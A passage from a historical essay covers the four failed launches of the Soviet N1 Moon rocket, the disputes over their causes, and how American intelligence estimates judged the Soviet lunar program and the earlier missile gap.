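By then the N1 was well over a year late. A secret decree had set the first launch for the third quarter of 1967, although nobody took that date seriously even at the time. A 14-meter-wide ring that carried the load of the first stage broke in strength tests. Engineers later found snapped bolts and cracks under the rivets. Repairing the first two rockets took almost a year. The digital flight computer made so many errors that the first N1 had to fly with an analog system.

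The rig for testing all the N1's electrical systems together was not ready in time, because officials watched the delivery dates for flight rockets closely but cared much less about equipment for test rigs. Engineers took the rocket out to the pad in May 1968 and tested the systems there instead.

The first N1 took off at 12:18 Moscow time on 21 February, carrying an uncrewed ship that was supposed to orbit the Moon and return. A third of a second later KORD shut down engine 12, and the control system stopped engine 24 on the opposite side, although both were working properly. The small explosive charges that opened the engine valves had caused an electrical surge in the wiring, which KORD registered as a pump spinning too fast.

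The stage could spare two engines and kept climbing. After six seconds, vibration broke a thin pipe leading to a pressure sensor, and hot gas began to escape. At 25 seconds another pipe broke and sprayed kerosene into the tail, which was on fire by 55 seconds. The flames burned through the cable insulation. The main power cables ran in the same bundles as KORD's wires, so current from the generators leaked into KORD. The system registered this as dangerous pressure changes in the engines and, 68.7 seconds after liftoff, shut down the remaining 28. The rocket hit the ground 52 kilometers from the pad.

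Chertok's team had seen the generators interfere with KORD during ground tests. They had cut the interference from 15 volts to 1 volt and considered the problem solved, but it reached 25 volts during the fire.

Chertok headed the inquiry into KORD, his own system, because commissions customarily had the person responsible for a suspect system investigate it. He found that KORD had issued both false commands. RussianSpaceWeb puts more weight on the broken pipes and the fire, and notes that Chertok never said whether the stage could have finished its job with its tail on fire. Both readings fit the evidence, and both involve a fault that spread from one system to another. Chertok believed that a test stand for the whole stage would have revealed much of this. His conclusion spreads the blame beyond his own department, but the sequence of events supports it. On such a stand, engineers could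 have seen electrical noise stop an engine, and probably the broken pipes as well, without losing a rocket.

Accounts also differ over whether the uncrewed capsule survived. According to one source, the escape rocket pulled it clear and it landed by parachute. But the historian Vladimir Antipov cites a pre-launch technical report that describes the escape rocket as a dummy.

Most of the program's leaders were fairly cheerful after the failed launch. The rocket had flown for more than a minute, and Mishin reportedly dismissed the failure as an accident. Vladimir Barmin, who had built the launch pads, consoled the others by saying that his pad was undamaged.

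### The second launch, 3 July 1969

Engineers separated the cables on the next rocket, wrapped the area around the engines in asbestos, and changed KORD so that it would no longer shut down engines in response to pressure changes in the gas generator. On 29 and 30 May they met at the launch site to decide whether the rocket was ready. At a rehearsal for the State Commission, Chertok said that nobody could predict what KORD would do if fire damaged the cables. Viktor Litvinov, an official from the ministry, advised him not to mention that to the commission.

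Barmin raised a more urgent danger at the same rehearsal. If KORD shut the engines down a few seconds after liftoff, the rocket would fall on his pad. He wanted the control engineers to block any shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds. After an argument, he agreed not to raise this with the commission, and Chertok and others promised to work on it, but they did not have time before the launch.

The second N1 took off at 23:18 on 3 July. Engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before liftoff. The rocket climbed about 200 meters while the blast and fire spread through the tail. KORD shut down four engines, and others stopped for reasons investigators could not work out. After 12 seconds only engine 18 was still running, and its thrust tipped the rocket over. At 15 seconds the escape system pulled the capsule clear. At 23 seconds the N1 fell back onto its launch pad with about 2,500 tons of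 propellant on board.

The explosions broke windows six kilometers away, and people in the town of Leninsk, 35 kilometers off, saw the glow. The officials in the bunker could not go outside for half an hour, and unburned kerosene was still raining down when they did. Nobody was hurt, because the range had evacuated the area. Barmin estimated that the pad would take at least a year to rebuild. The second pad, three kilometers away, was almost untouched. That October Brezhnev took a visiting Czechoslovak delegation there to see a full-size model of the N1, while a high fence hid the ruined pad.

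Everyone agreed that the failure had begun in the oxygen pump of engine 8. Kuznetsov's bureau insisted that something had fallen into the pump, probably a small steel part from a pressure sensor. Ivan Raikov, an engine specialist in Mishin's bureau, told Mishin privately that the pump had more likely destroyed itself. The gaps between its moving and fixed parts were so small that a slight shift of the shaft could make the parts touch. In liquid oxygen, the heat from that contact would be enough to cause an explosion.

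The physical evidence did not show whether a loose part had made the pump explode or the pump had exploded by itself. If a loose part was to blame, engineers could fit filters and carry on, but if the pumps could explode by themselves, the engines were unsafe and the flights would have to stop. Mishin and Kuznetsov had approved the engines together, and Mishin was not willing to blame Kuznetsov. When Ustinov, by now the party secretary responsible for the defense industry, privately asked Glushko for his opinion, Glushko said he did not believe in an evil spirit that threw objects into pumps.

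Thirteen days after the explosion, Apollo 11 took off for the Moon.

### The third launch, 27 June 1971

The third N1 flew almost two years later. Barmin had refused to allow another launch until the engines could no longer shut down right above his pad, so the control engineers blocked any shutdown for the first 50 seconds. They fitted springs that would steer the rocket away from the pad even if it lost electric power. Kuznetsov's bureau widened the gaps inside the pumps, and engineers added filters to keep out loose objects.

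This time the engines kept running, but the rocket began to roll about its long axis. The exhaust from 30 closely packed engines twisted the rocket much more strongly than the designers had predicted, and the small nozzles meant to prevent roll were too weak to counter it. The roll grew faster until the rocket broke apart. RussianSpaceWeb puts the failure at 50.1 seconds, just after the block on shutdown ended. The launch took place shortly after two in the morning in Moscow, when it was still 26 June in Greenwich, so some books give the earlier date.

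The new precautions worked, since the rocket cleared the pad and engineers used the same pad for the next launch. The failure also weakens the argument that a test stand would have solved everything. A stage bolted to the ground cannot roll, so engineers would have discovered the twisting force on a stand only if they had thought to measure it.

### The fourth launch, 23 November 1972

The fourth rocket took another 17 months to prepare. RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket* reports that four small steering engines replaced the weak nozzles, a digital computer was at last ready, and a new system could smother fires with freon gas. About 13,000 sensors recorded what happened on board. The rocket carried a dummy lander and a working version of the ship that was to take cosmonauts into orbit around the Moon. On this flight, the ship was to orbit the Moon without a crew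 and come down in the Indian Ocean.

The people in charge were under severe strain. Mishin went into hospital in late August, and his first deputy, Sergei Okhapkin, then had a stroke. The minister put Chertok in technical charge of the launch, although Chertok protested. When the rocket reached the pad, a general reported 17 problems with its control instruments and more than 100 with the system for sending data to the ground, and asked whether preparations should continue. Engineers replaced many of the instruments and went ahead.

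Chertok dates the launch to 24 November. RussianSpaceWeb gives 23 November, which is more likely because its detailed account of the inquiry describes investigators meeting on the afternoon of the 24th after a night without sleep.

The rocket took off at 9:11 a.m. and flew longer than any N1 before it. At 94.5 seconds the six inner engines shut down on schedule, and people in the bunker began to hope. The first stage exploded about twelve seconds later, just seven seconds before the second stage was due to take over. The escape system worked, and the ship's capsule landed safely.

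Investigators had only a fraction of a second of data between the first sign of trouble and the loss of most of the transmitters. To find the cause, they looked at the order in which the signals stopped. The signal from engine 4 stopped first. The signal from engine 3, next to it, stopped four thousandths of a second later, and the signal from engine 22, on the far side of the rocket, stopped within three hundredths of a second. Sensors had also recorded three sharp jolts near engine 4. Most investigators concluded that its oxygen pump had exploded, as engine 8's had in 1969.

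Kuznetsov disagreed again. He argued that stopping six engines at once had sent a shock through the propellant pipes and broken them, and that the leaking propellant had then caught fire. Dmitri Kozlov, who was in charge of building the rocket, answered that the structure was easily strong enough to survive the shutdown. When the commission met in July 1973 to approve its findings, Kuznetsov walked out before the discussion of the cause, because his engineers had not finished examining the wreckage. The commission blamed the pump of engine 4 and listed a broken bearing, worn seals and a broken shaft as possible causes of its failure.

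The evidence favored the commission. But the commission seems to have taken Kuznetsov's idea more seriously than its verdict suggests, since it also ordered engineers to find a gentler way to shut down the engines and to replace some pipe joints with welds. The dispute was also between two ministries. Kuznetsov's bureau belonged to the aviation industry, and most of the other organizations belonged to the ministry for missiles and space. An aviation research institute official who had led the 1967 review of the engines also rejected the findings.

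### The cancellation and what became of the engines

A fifth rocket was almost complete and due to fly at the end of 1974. That May, the government replaced Mishin with Glushko as head of Korolev's old bureau. Glushko, who had opposed the N1's engines for more than a decade, suspended work on the rocket at once. A government decree formally ended the program in 1976. Workers cut up the remaining rockets, and pieces of their tanks and casings still serve as sheds, shelters and playground structures around the launch site.

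Kuznetsov's engines were used long after the N1 itself. By 1974 his bureau had developed an improved version, the NK-33, which could run more than once, so the factory could test each engine before it flew. He is said to have ignored an order to destroy his stock and kept the engines in a warehouse. In the 1990s the American company Aerojet bought several dozen of them. From 2013 they powered the first stage of the American Antares rocket, which carried supplies to the International Space Station. The Russian Soyuz-2.1v rocket also used the NK-33.

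Antares flew successfully four times. In October 2014 the fifth rocket exploded seconds after liftoff, and investigators traced the failure to the oxygen pump of one of the old engines. NASA reviewers could not determine whether the cause was a weakness in the pump's design, a foreign object or a manufacturing fault. Engineers had argued over similar possibilities after the N1 explosion of 1969. By 2014 the engines were about forty years old, so the accident is poor evidence of how they would have performed when new. But the earlier successes show that Kuznetsov's basic design was sound.

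### Would more money or time have saved the N1?

Supporters of the N1 reasonably thought in 1974 that they were close to success. The fourth rocket had come within seconds of completing its first-stage burn, and the next one would have had engines that the factory could test. Other Soviet rockets had also begun badly. Chelomei's Proton (the UR-500) failed three times between September 1967 and April 1968 on attempts to send spacecraft around the Moon, and again in January 1969. It later launched space stations for decades.

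The argument against them is that the four flights had tested very little. No N1 flew long enough to start its second stage. The third stage, the two smaller stages that would take the ships to the Moon, and the lander would all have had to work in sequence, and each might have failed in its own way. Proton's engineers could learn from a launch every few months, but the N1 flew only four times in almost four years. The first three failures had mainly different causes, so correcting one did little to prevent the next.

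With more time, the N1 would probably have worked, but it would not have put a Soviet crew on the Moon first, because the Americans landed 17 days after its second launch. Without that goal, the N1 had no customer. Keldysh had already said in January 1969 that the country could not build such a rocket for its own sake and then look for a use for it.

More money would have helped most in the early 1960s, when it could have paid for a first-stage test stand and engines that the factory could test before flight. The first failure would then probably have happened on the ground, and perhaps the second too. But money alone would not have been enough. Chertok thought two first-stage failures should have led the program to halt flights and rethink how it tested the rocket. By his account, none of the designers, himself included, ever proposed this, and neither did Keldysh, Ustinov, the Politburo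 or the minister.

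## What American intelligence saw, missed and misjudged

The Soviet public first read about the N1 in 1989, but American satellites had photographed its launch site under construction in 1963. From December 1967 they photographed a giant rocket standing on the pad. The pictures did not show what the rocket was for, how well it worked or when the Soviets meant to fly it, so the CIA and other American agencies had to infer this. They put their main conclusions into National Intelligence Estimates for the president and other senior officials. The US government released most of the estimates on Soviet spaceflight in the 1990s, so historians can now compare them with what was happening in the Soviet Union at the time.

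### What each source could deliver

Satellite photographs supplied most of what American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet rockets that had not yet flown. *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016) describes the main types of satellite. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed large areas of the Soviet Union. In 1963 it flew eleven missions, nine of which returned film, and its best pictures showed details about ten feet across. GAMBIT, which began flying in 1963, covered much less ground but could show details two feet across.

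Neither satellite photographed many rockets in the open, so photo-interpreters mostly studied construction. They looked for "signatures", features that pointed to a particular use, as the historian Dwayne Day explains in The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*. A pit for carrying away hot exhaust, for example, suggested a launch pad. The satellites photographed each site only occasionally, so interpreters could miss anything that happened between photographs and left no mark on the ground.

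Once a rocket flew, the agencies could try to intercept its telemetry, the measurements it sends by radio to its controllers. Telemetry showed how a rocket performed and helped analysts work out its mission. The United States had listening posts in Turkey and Iran, and it sent ships and aircraft to record the last part of Soviet test flights to Kamchatka and the Pacific. But telemetry signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a station can't receive them until the rocket rises above its horizon. If the station is at distance *d* from the launch site, the rocket must reach a height of roughly *d*²/(2*R*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. At 1,000 kilometers this is about 78 kilometers, far higher than a rocket climbs in its first minute.

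American intelligence agencies were good at counting Soviet launches, including those that the Soviets hid. Radars detected launches, followed satellites and helped analysts estimate the satellites' size. By April 1963 the agencies had counted three Soviet Moon launches that year, according to a memorandum summarized in The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing*. Moscow had announced only one, Luna 4. In September 1965 the CIA counted eighteen Soviet Moon launches since 1958, and later records give the same total. By that month the Soviets had announced only six Luna probes.

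The Soviet ship *Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* was stationed at Havana during flights around the Moon and relayed data from spacecraft there. Day writes in The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* that the ship's movements hinted at coming launches, and that the US Navy often sent a vessel to follow it.

Soviet publications were less useful because they left out so much and were sometimes deliberately misleading. When the Soviets announced the weight of the Proton rocket's first satellites, they included the rocket's empty last stage. Wade (2001) points out in *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* that the CIA credited that version of Proton with a payload of about 12 tons, although the true figure was little more than 8.

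Human sources added little. David Doyle, one of fewer than a dozen photo-interpreters working on Soviet missiles, never heard of an agent at the launch site. Some of the best information came from American scientists and officials who had met their Soviet counterparts. The CIA also collected remarks by cosmonauts. In 1965 Vladimir Komarov told a Czech reporter that if the Americans landed on the Moon in "1969 + X", the Soviets would do so in "1969 + (X–1)". A CIA official noted that this was probably the closest the Soviets would ever come to naming a date openly.

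None of these sources revealed much about research and design. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, warned CIA officials in November 1962 that clear signs of a Moon program might appear only late in its development. The agencies acknowledged in the July 1971 estimate that they could observe only a small part of the research behind any new system. The quarrel over propellants and the decision not to build a test stand for the N1's first stage produced nothing that a satellite could photograph.

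### The forecasts and the facts

Analysts forecasting a Soviet landing sometimes overestimated what the Soviets could do and sometimes wrongly doubted that they were trying.

| Document | Judgment | Stated confidence | What was true at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1961 estimate | The Soviets could land people on the Moon by about 1969 | "Earliest possible" date | No landing program existed |
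| Late 1962 estimate and April 1963 memorandum | They will try to land before the Americans or in close competition with them | "Better than even" | The government had approved the N1 but not a landing |
| January 1965 estimate | A landing in time to compete with Apollo is not their aim | A belief; the authors could not rule out an attempt in 1968–69 | The government had ordered a landing five months earlier, for 1967–68 |
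| March 1967 estimate | They could land in mid-to-late 1969, but 1970–71 is most likely; they are probably not trying to match Apollo | "Probably" | Soviet plans put a landing in the third quarter of 1969 at the earliest |
| June 1969 estimate | A landing is not likely before 1972, and the J vehicle has not flown | 1970 "highly unlikely"; late 1971 possible | The first N1 had crashed in February |
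| July 1971 estimate | They planned to launch the J vehicle in February 1969 but cancelled | They "appeared" to have planned it | Three N1s had flown, the first of them in February 1969 |
| December 1973 estimate | A landing is still their aim but unlikely before the 1980s | Possible by the end of the 1970s if test flights succeed | Four N1s had failed, and Glushko suspended the program five months later |

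### Guesses before there was a program

The date in the April 1961 estimate was a guess. Analysts assumed that the Soviets were planning a landing because it was the obvious goal. Kennedy had the estimate when he decided a month later to send Americans to the Moon, but Day argues that secret intelligence played little part in the decision. Kennedy wanted to end an impression of American weakness, which had grown stronger after the public news of Gagarin's flight.

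Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, admitted in an April 1963 memorandum that the analysts still had no evidence of a Soviet moon landing program. He nevertheless kept the odds of a competitive attempt at better than even, a figure he took from an earlier estimate, presumably the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1962). The analysts had guessed correctly, but there was no plan for them to detect in 1963, because the Soviet government did not order a landing until August 1964.

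In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote to Dryden about a visit to the Soviet Union. Keldysh had told him that the country had rejected plans for a crewed Moon landing, at least for the time being. Keldysh was telling the truth, but that same month Korolev ranked the Moon first among his own aims for the N1. The letter caused trouble for NASA, because newspapers began to write that it was racing itself to the Moon and wasting taxpayers' money.

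### A launch complex without a known purpose

In the spring and summer of 1963, photo-interpreters noticed two new construction sites at Tyura-Tam. They labeled the area a "new support area" but did not yet know its purpose. It was close to the facilities from which the Soviets had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, and Doyle and his colleagues suspected a connection with human spaceflight. By April 1964 they could see that it was a launch complex with two enormous buildings, and they named it Complex J. Analysts called the rocket that would fly from it the J vehicle.

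Some CIA analysts were unsure for several months what the complex was for, and asked the photo-interpreters to compare it with missile silos. The interpreters answered that it looked nothing like a silo. Sayre Stevens, who combined photographs with every other kind of source, had already concluded in a report in the summer of 1963 that there was no evidence of a Soviet program to land people on the Moon. His superiors did not publish it. In a second report in 1964, he argued that the Soviets were building Complex J without the urgency of a race. He thought they more likely wanted the rocket for a space station, an idea they often discussed in public. The CIA did not publish this report either.

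Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, the CIA's head of science and technology, had stopped the reports to protect Apollo. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had been telling people there was evidence that the Soviets were racing to the Moon, and a CIA report to the contrary could have weakened his case for funding. Wheelon did not remember intervening. He told Day that he would not have hesitated to undercut Webb, but would have wanted to be very sure of such a conclusion, because it would affect national policy and might reach Congress and the press.

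Wheelon's explanation is plausible, since Stevens later conceded that he had lacked hard facts. Stevens's first report was accurate when he wrote it. But the Soviet government ordered a landing in August 1964, so a published CIA report denying that such a program existed would soon have been badly wrong.

Better photographs could not have shown in 1963 whether the Soviets were going to the Moon, because their government was building a launch site for the N1 before it had decided what to do with the rocket. Its designers were also considering other payloads, including a large space station. Stevens looked for the many preparatory steps that NASA was taking, and when he did not find them, he concluded that the Soviets were probably not going to the Moon. In fact, they were trying to get there with much less preparation. Stevens later thought that NASA's example had influenced him too much.

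### Webb's question of 1965

In September 1965 Webb asked the CIA how likely it was that the Soviets were competing with Apollo, and what would follow if they were. The CIA's *Response to Mr. Webb's Request for Views on Soviet Manned Lunar Landing* (1965), an internal memorandum, supported the January estimate. Donald Chamberlain, the director of scientific intelligence, wrote in it that the Soviets seemed certain to want a landing eventually, but probably did not mean to attempt one in 1968 or 1969. Complex J still did not clearly indicate how big its rocket was.

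Chamberlain expected the Soviets to assemble the rocket at Complex J, bolt it down there and fire its engines before flying it, so he concluded that it would probably not fly before 1968. He was right about the date, but the Soviets never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground. An American engineer would have thought this test essential, and Chamberlain apparently assumed that Soviet engineers did too.

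Kent then drafted an answer for Webb, which Day describes in The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*. In it, he also doubted that the Soviets were keeping to Apollo's schedule. He put their earliest possible landing at about mid-1969 and thought they might speed up if the American program slipped. Someone wrote beside this passage that the Soviets might also slow down further. The CIA never sent the draft to NASA. Wheelon persuaded the CIA's director, William Raborn, to give the question to a new Space Intelligence Panel, which met in late October.

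The CIA's *Conclusions Reached by Space Intelligence Panel* stated that Soviet activity was consistent with a Moon landing, a large space station or a flight around the Moon. It added that if the Soviets were racing, they were "from 0 to 18 months behind".

Day calls the panel's assessment remarkably accurate. It was more open than Kent's to the possibility that the Soviets had a landing program, which they did. But its conclusions covered almost every possibility, and its range of estimates began with the Soviets tied with the Americans. By early 1964, Chertok had judged the Soviets to be at least two years behind, so the panel probably overestimated how close they were.

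The CIA's estimate of March 1967, which went to President Johnson, put the first test of the J vehicle, the N1, at about mid-1968. Wade gives the Soviets' own target as March 1968. The rocket first flew in February 1969, so the CIA's date was closer than the Soviets'. But the CIA still thought the Soviets were probably not trying to match Apollo, even though they had been under orders since 1964 to land on the Moon. Wade adds that the American capsule fire in January 1967 had given them new hope of landing first.

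### Sizing the J vehicle from photographs

In March 1968 an intelligence committee reported that a satellite had photographed a rocket almost 100 meters tall at Complex J. The members thought it was a mock-up for checking the pad, like the one NASA had used for its Saturn V. The pictures also showed a service tower of about 135 meters, two lightning towers of 180 meters and a steel transporter 60 meters long. Even the telemetry antennas on the roof of the assembly building were visible.

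Analysts could measure the rocket from such pictures and estimate how much propellant it held, but they could not see the engines running or learn how much the empty stages weighed. The 1971 estimate acknowledged that every figure for the rocket's capabilities came from photographs and from assumptions about its technology. It assumed ordinary propellants and engines about as good as the best of the time.

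| | March 1967 estimate | June 1969 estimate | The N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage thrust (tons) | 3,600–7,300 | 5,400–6,400 | About 4,500 |
| Payload in low orbit (tons) | 90–135 | About 135 | 95 planned; about 70 on the first rocket |

In 1967 the analysts had to base their estimates on the launch complex alone, and they gave ranges wide enough to include the true values. By 1969 they had pictures of the rocket itself, and their estimates were narrower but all too high.

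American analysts also misjudged how the Soviets would use the rocket. In the CIA's June 1969 estimate, *The Soviet Space Program*, they thought the Soviets would most likely launch two J vehicles and dock their payloads in Earth orbit before leaving for the Moon. They reasoned that Soviet spacecraft were too heavy and unsophisticated for a single launch to be enough. In fact, the Soviets planned to land with a single N1, which was less powerful than the analysts believed, and its designers were willing to take more risk with weight than the analysts expected.

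### The launch that analysts missed

The same estimate, dated 19 June 1969, stated that the J vehicle had not flown and that there was no evidence of major technical difficulties. The first N1 had taken off on 21 February and crashed. Analysts had been expecting a launch at about that time, but two years later they still believed that the Soviets had planned it for 22 February and then called it off for unknown reasons.

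The rocket never rose high enough for distant listening posts to pick up its signals. It crashed well away from the pad, so satellite photographs taken afterward would have shown the pad empty but undamaged. The CIA had already seen the pad both with and without a rocket, and took this as a sign that the Soviets were testing their equipment for setting the rocket upright.

The second N1 fell back onto its pad on 3 July, two weeks after the estimate. According to Day, the explosion was too big to miss and showed up in satellite photographs and probably on seismic instruments. By the third launch, in June 1971, the agencies could monitor at least part of a short flight, and the estimate written that July correctly gave its length as 50 seconds. But the CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (1973) still left out the first launch, counting three launches of the rocket when there had been four.

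The analysts' failure to detect the launch had little effect on their forecast of a Moon landing. The June 1969 estimate put a landing no earlier than 1972, partly because the J vehicle seemed to be late and partly because the smaller Proton kept failing. That January, Keldysh had privately proposed 1972 too. Knowing about the crash would have given the analysts a reason to forecast a later date and corrected their belief that the rocket had no serious problems.

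### Zond and the decision to send Apollo 8 around the Moon

American analysts could follow the Zond flights, the uncrewed tests of the L1 ship, much more closely. The ships, launched on Proton rockets, flew high and long enough for tracking stations to observe them. In March 1967 the CIA judged that Proton with an extra stage could send a crew around the Moon, but not before the first half of 1968. According to Wade, the Soviets were then planning a crewed flight as early as June 1967. The CIA's estimate was more cautious than the Soviet plan but still too optimistic, because no crew ever flew.

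In October 1967, seven months after the estimate, an internal CIA review contradicted it, concluding that Proton could not lift enough for such a flight. The Space Review points out that this was wrong and that the agency learned of the Zond program within months.

The CIA's 1969 estimate reported that the four-stage Proton had failed in seven of eleven launches. It also reported that Zond 5 had looped around the Moon in September 1968 and come down in the Indian Ocean, after slowing so sharply that a passenger would have felt up to 16 times normal gravity. Zond 6 re-entered more gently and came down in the Soviet Union. The analysts did not know whether Zond could carry people, though the Soviets had designed it to.

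In the summer of 1968 NASA decided to send Apollo 8 and its crew around the Moon that December instead of keeping them in Earth orbit as planned. In late October Carl Duckett, Wheelon's successor, told a CIA meeting that the decision was "a direct product" of an intelligence briefing on Soviet intentions. If he was right, the Zond flights led NASA to change the mission.

Day thinks Duckett was probably exaggerating. Apollo's lunar lander was not ready for its test flight, and NASA did not want to wait for it. That spring, before anyone was very worried about a Soviet flight around the Moon, some NASA officials had discussed making one. The order of events also supports Day. When NASA first made the decision, the Soviets had made one partly successful test flight and lost two ships in launch failures. Zond 5, the first of these ships to go around the Moon and return, did not fly until September.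 Duckett also had an interest in making his agency look influential, and he could not have known everything NASA had considered. On this evidence, Zond was an additional reason for a decision NASA was already inclined to make.

### Who ran the program

The CIA was slower than some outsiders to work out who led the Soviet program. In 1960 it knew that Korolev had been a talented designer in the early 1950s, but not what he had done since. In April 1961 it still thought that an Academy commission was directing Soviet spaceflight, though the commission had almost no real power. Siddiqi (2008), in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*, finds that the CIA understood the program's technology fairly well but its management poorly.

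Grigori Tokaty, a Soviet officer who had defected to Britain, named Korolev in a London lecture in September 1961 as one of the chief designers of the rockets for Sputnik and Vostok. Few people took notice, and Tokaty was not an ideal witness, since he exaggerated his own part in Soviet rocketry. In November 1963, Western reporters at the wedding of the cosmonauts Tereshkova and Nikolayev heard that Korolev and Glushko were among the guests. Theodore Shabad of *The New York Times* then named both men as probable leaders of the program, but could not tell which was the Chief Designer.

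In 1964, government researchers at the Library of Congress identified Korolev using only publicly available Soviet publications. Their main clue was an article in a 1962 Soviet book that the censors had approved. It disclosed that the unnamed chief designer of Vostok had given a paper at a Moscow conference in 1935 and had sent his recent book to the spaceflight pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

The researchers found only two important Soviet books on rockets from 1934 and 1935, one by Mikhail Tikhonravov and the other by Korolev. Newspapers of the 1930s showed that Tsiolkovsky had met Tikhonravov and exchanged letters with him, so he would hardly have needed to ask for Tikhonravov's address. That left Korolev, who had also spoken at the conference. The researchers checked their conclusion against several hundred other publications and found nothing that contradicted it. *Fortune* magazine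 named Korolev as the Chief Designer eight days before he died in January 1966.

By 1969 the CIA had a better picture of the institutions. It correctly identified Dmitry Ustinov as a key figure and described the Military-Industrial Commission as central. But it described the industrial ministries as something like contractors, filling orders from the armed forces, the Academy and other customers. The N1 had begun with a designer's proposal rather than a customer's order. This misunderstanding may help explain why, as Day observes, the CIA noticed how slowly the Moon program was moving but could not identify the cause.

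Analysts were also unsure what the program cost. They calculated what it would have cost to build similar systems in the United States, and by this method Soviet spending on space rose from about $800 million in 1960 to about $8 billion in 1971. The 1973 estimate warned that the trend was far more reliable than the amounts.

### How good were the estimates?

In The Space Review's *Apollo's shadow*, Day concludes that American intelligence agencies did "a remarkably good job" of assessing Soviet capabilities in space. He concedes that they made some missteps, but no major ones, and that they expected the Soviet Moon program to move faster than it did. He adds that before Sputnik they warned the White House that a Soviet satellite was coming and could be a propaganda victory.

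His case is strongest on the question that mattered most to NASA, whether the Soviets would land on the Moon first. From 1965 on, the agencies consistently judged that they probably would not. They reached this view while Soviet engineers were still promising their own government a landing by 1968, and when the only pictures the agencies had of the Moon program showed a building site. The agencies also counted hidden failures and recognized the weakness of Proton. Their missile estimates of the late 1950s, made before they had satellite photographs, were much worse.

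But the agencies were partly right for the wrong reasons. In 1965 and 1967 they attributed the slow Soviet pace to the Soviets probably not racing, when the Soviets were racing and falling behind. Either explanation led to the same forecast, but a government trying to land first might have taken dangerous chances if Apollo had suffered another long delay. Kent allowed for this when he wrote that the Soviets might speed up.

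Day's judgment that none of the missteps were major is harder to accept for the N1 itself. The agencies overestimated its power, missed its first launch and wrote four months later that they saw no sign of serious trouble. By 1973 they understood its problems much better. That year's estimate criticized Soviet ground testing for leaving faults to appear in flight, where solving one problem only revealed the next. It blamed management as well as technology. The agencies still believed the Soviets meant to land on the Moon. They expected test flights to continue through at least 1974, but the N1 never flew again.

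## The missile gap and the later belief that there had been no Moon race

American intelligence agencies judged the Soviet Moon program fairly well in the late 1960s. A few years earlier, they had estimated that the Soviet Union had many times more intercontinental missiles than it did, and much of the American public believed in a "missile gap". By the mid-1970s, well-informed people were making the opposite mistake and thought the Soviet Union had never tried to land on the Moon. Soviet secrecy made both mistakes possible, and Soviet officials encouraged them.

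### Khrushchev's missile claims

Khrushchev began boasting about the R-7 when it had barely flown. In 1960, CIA analysts reviewing his statements found that he had claimed in 1957 to have "outstripped" the United States in ICBMs. In November 1957, as Time's *Russia Shooting Match* reported, he told an American correspondent that nobody could stop Soviet missiles, and he invited doubters to a rocket contest, like a rifle-shooting match.

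In January 1959 Khrushchev announced that "series production" of ICBMs had begun. Weapons and Warfare, a website of popular military history, adds two stories that are harder to check. In one, from December 1958, he supposedly told Senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a rocket with too long a range to test inside the Soviet Union, then circled Minneapolis on a map so that he would remember to spare Humphrey's city. In the other, he boasted that the country was turning out missiles like sausages.

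The R-7 had a single launch pad at the time. Outsiders could not check this, and Khrushchev's claims sounded plausible after the Sputniks.

### How an arbitrary number became a forecast

*The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), which the CIA has since released, was the agencies' first detailed estimate of the size of the future Soviet force. They first worked out how powerful the rocket had to be from the announced weights of the Sputnik satellites. They had also tracked at least 300 launches of shorter-range Soviet missiles since 1953, few of which had failed. They knew of four launches of the new rocket, but according to The Living Moon's *What did the CIA know and when did they know it?*, they had missed its failures in May and July.

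The analysts defined a "first" capability as ten missiles and a "substantial" one as 500, and stated that both numbers were arbitrary. A force of 500 would require peak production of about 40 missiles a month, 50 launch sites and some 28,000 men to operate them. The missiles and sites would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending mainly on how strongly the sites were built. The analysts concluded that the Soviet economy could afford this. They expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviets could have 100 one year later and 500 one or two years after that.

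They had no evidence that the Soviets planned such a program, and said so. But their first conclusion was that Moscow would seek a "substantial" ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and they had defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Together, the conclusion and the definition implied a forecast of 500 missiles by about 1961.

In August 1958 *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, moved the dates slightly later, to 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that these numbers measured what the Soviets could produce, not what they were likely to want. Even an expert reader could overlook this distinction. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the White House, was responsible for one of the estimate's qualifying phrases. Yet according to *Memorandum From Briber to Killian*,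 he agreed with "the final estimate of 500 Soviet missiles" and thought the Soviets would have nearly 100 by the end of 1959.

The CIA repeated in November 1958 that the numbers were arbitrary and did not represent Soviet goals. In February 1959 it explained that it had chosen them as yardsticks because it had no evidence of Soviet intentions.

The analysts also underestimated the R-7's warhead, which made the forecast worse. They thought the missile was designed to carry about 2,000 pounds, less than a fifth of the real figure. In August 1958 they considered a warhead of 5,000 pounds but thought it less likely, because a missile large enough to carry it would be hard to move and launch. The R-7 did have these problems, which is why the Soviets put so few into service.

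### What the agencies expected and what the Soviets had

From 1960 on, the agencies forecast the number of launchers rather than missiles. Their estimates for mid-1961 fell steadily as that date approached.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | A few |
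| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

The agency figures in the second row come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which a CIA official received that May.

The R-7 was still the only Soviet ICBM in service in mid-1961, and by The Living Moon's count the Soviets built only five operational pads for it. Khrushchev's son Sergei told the National Park Service in an interview that he thought his father had about six missiles when his father discussed the nuclear balance with Kennedy. The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was therefore around 30 times too high, and the June 1961 estimate was at least ten times too high. Even the September estimate was probably too high.

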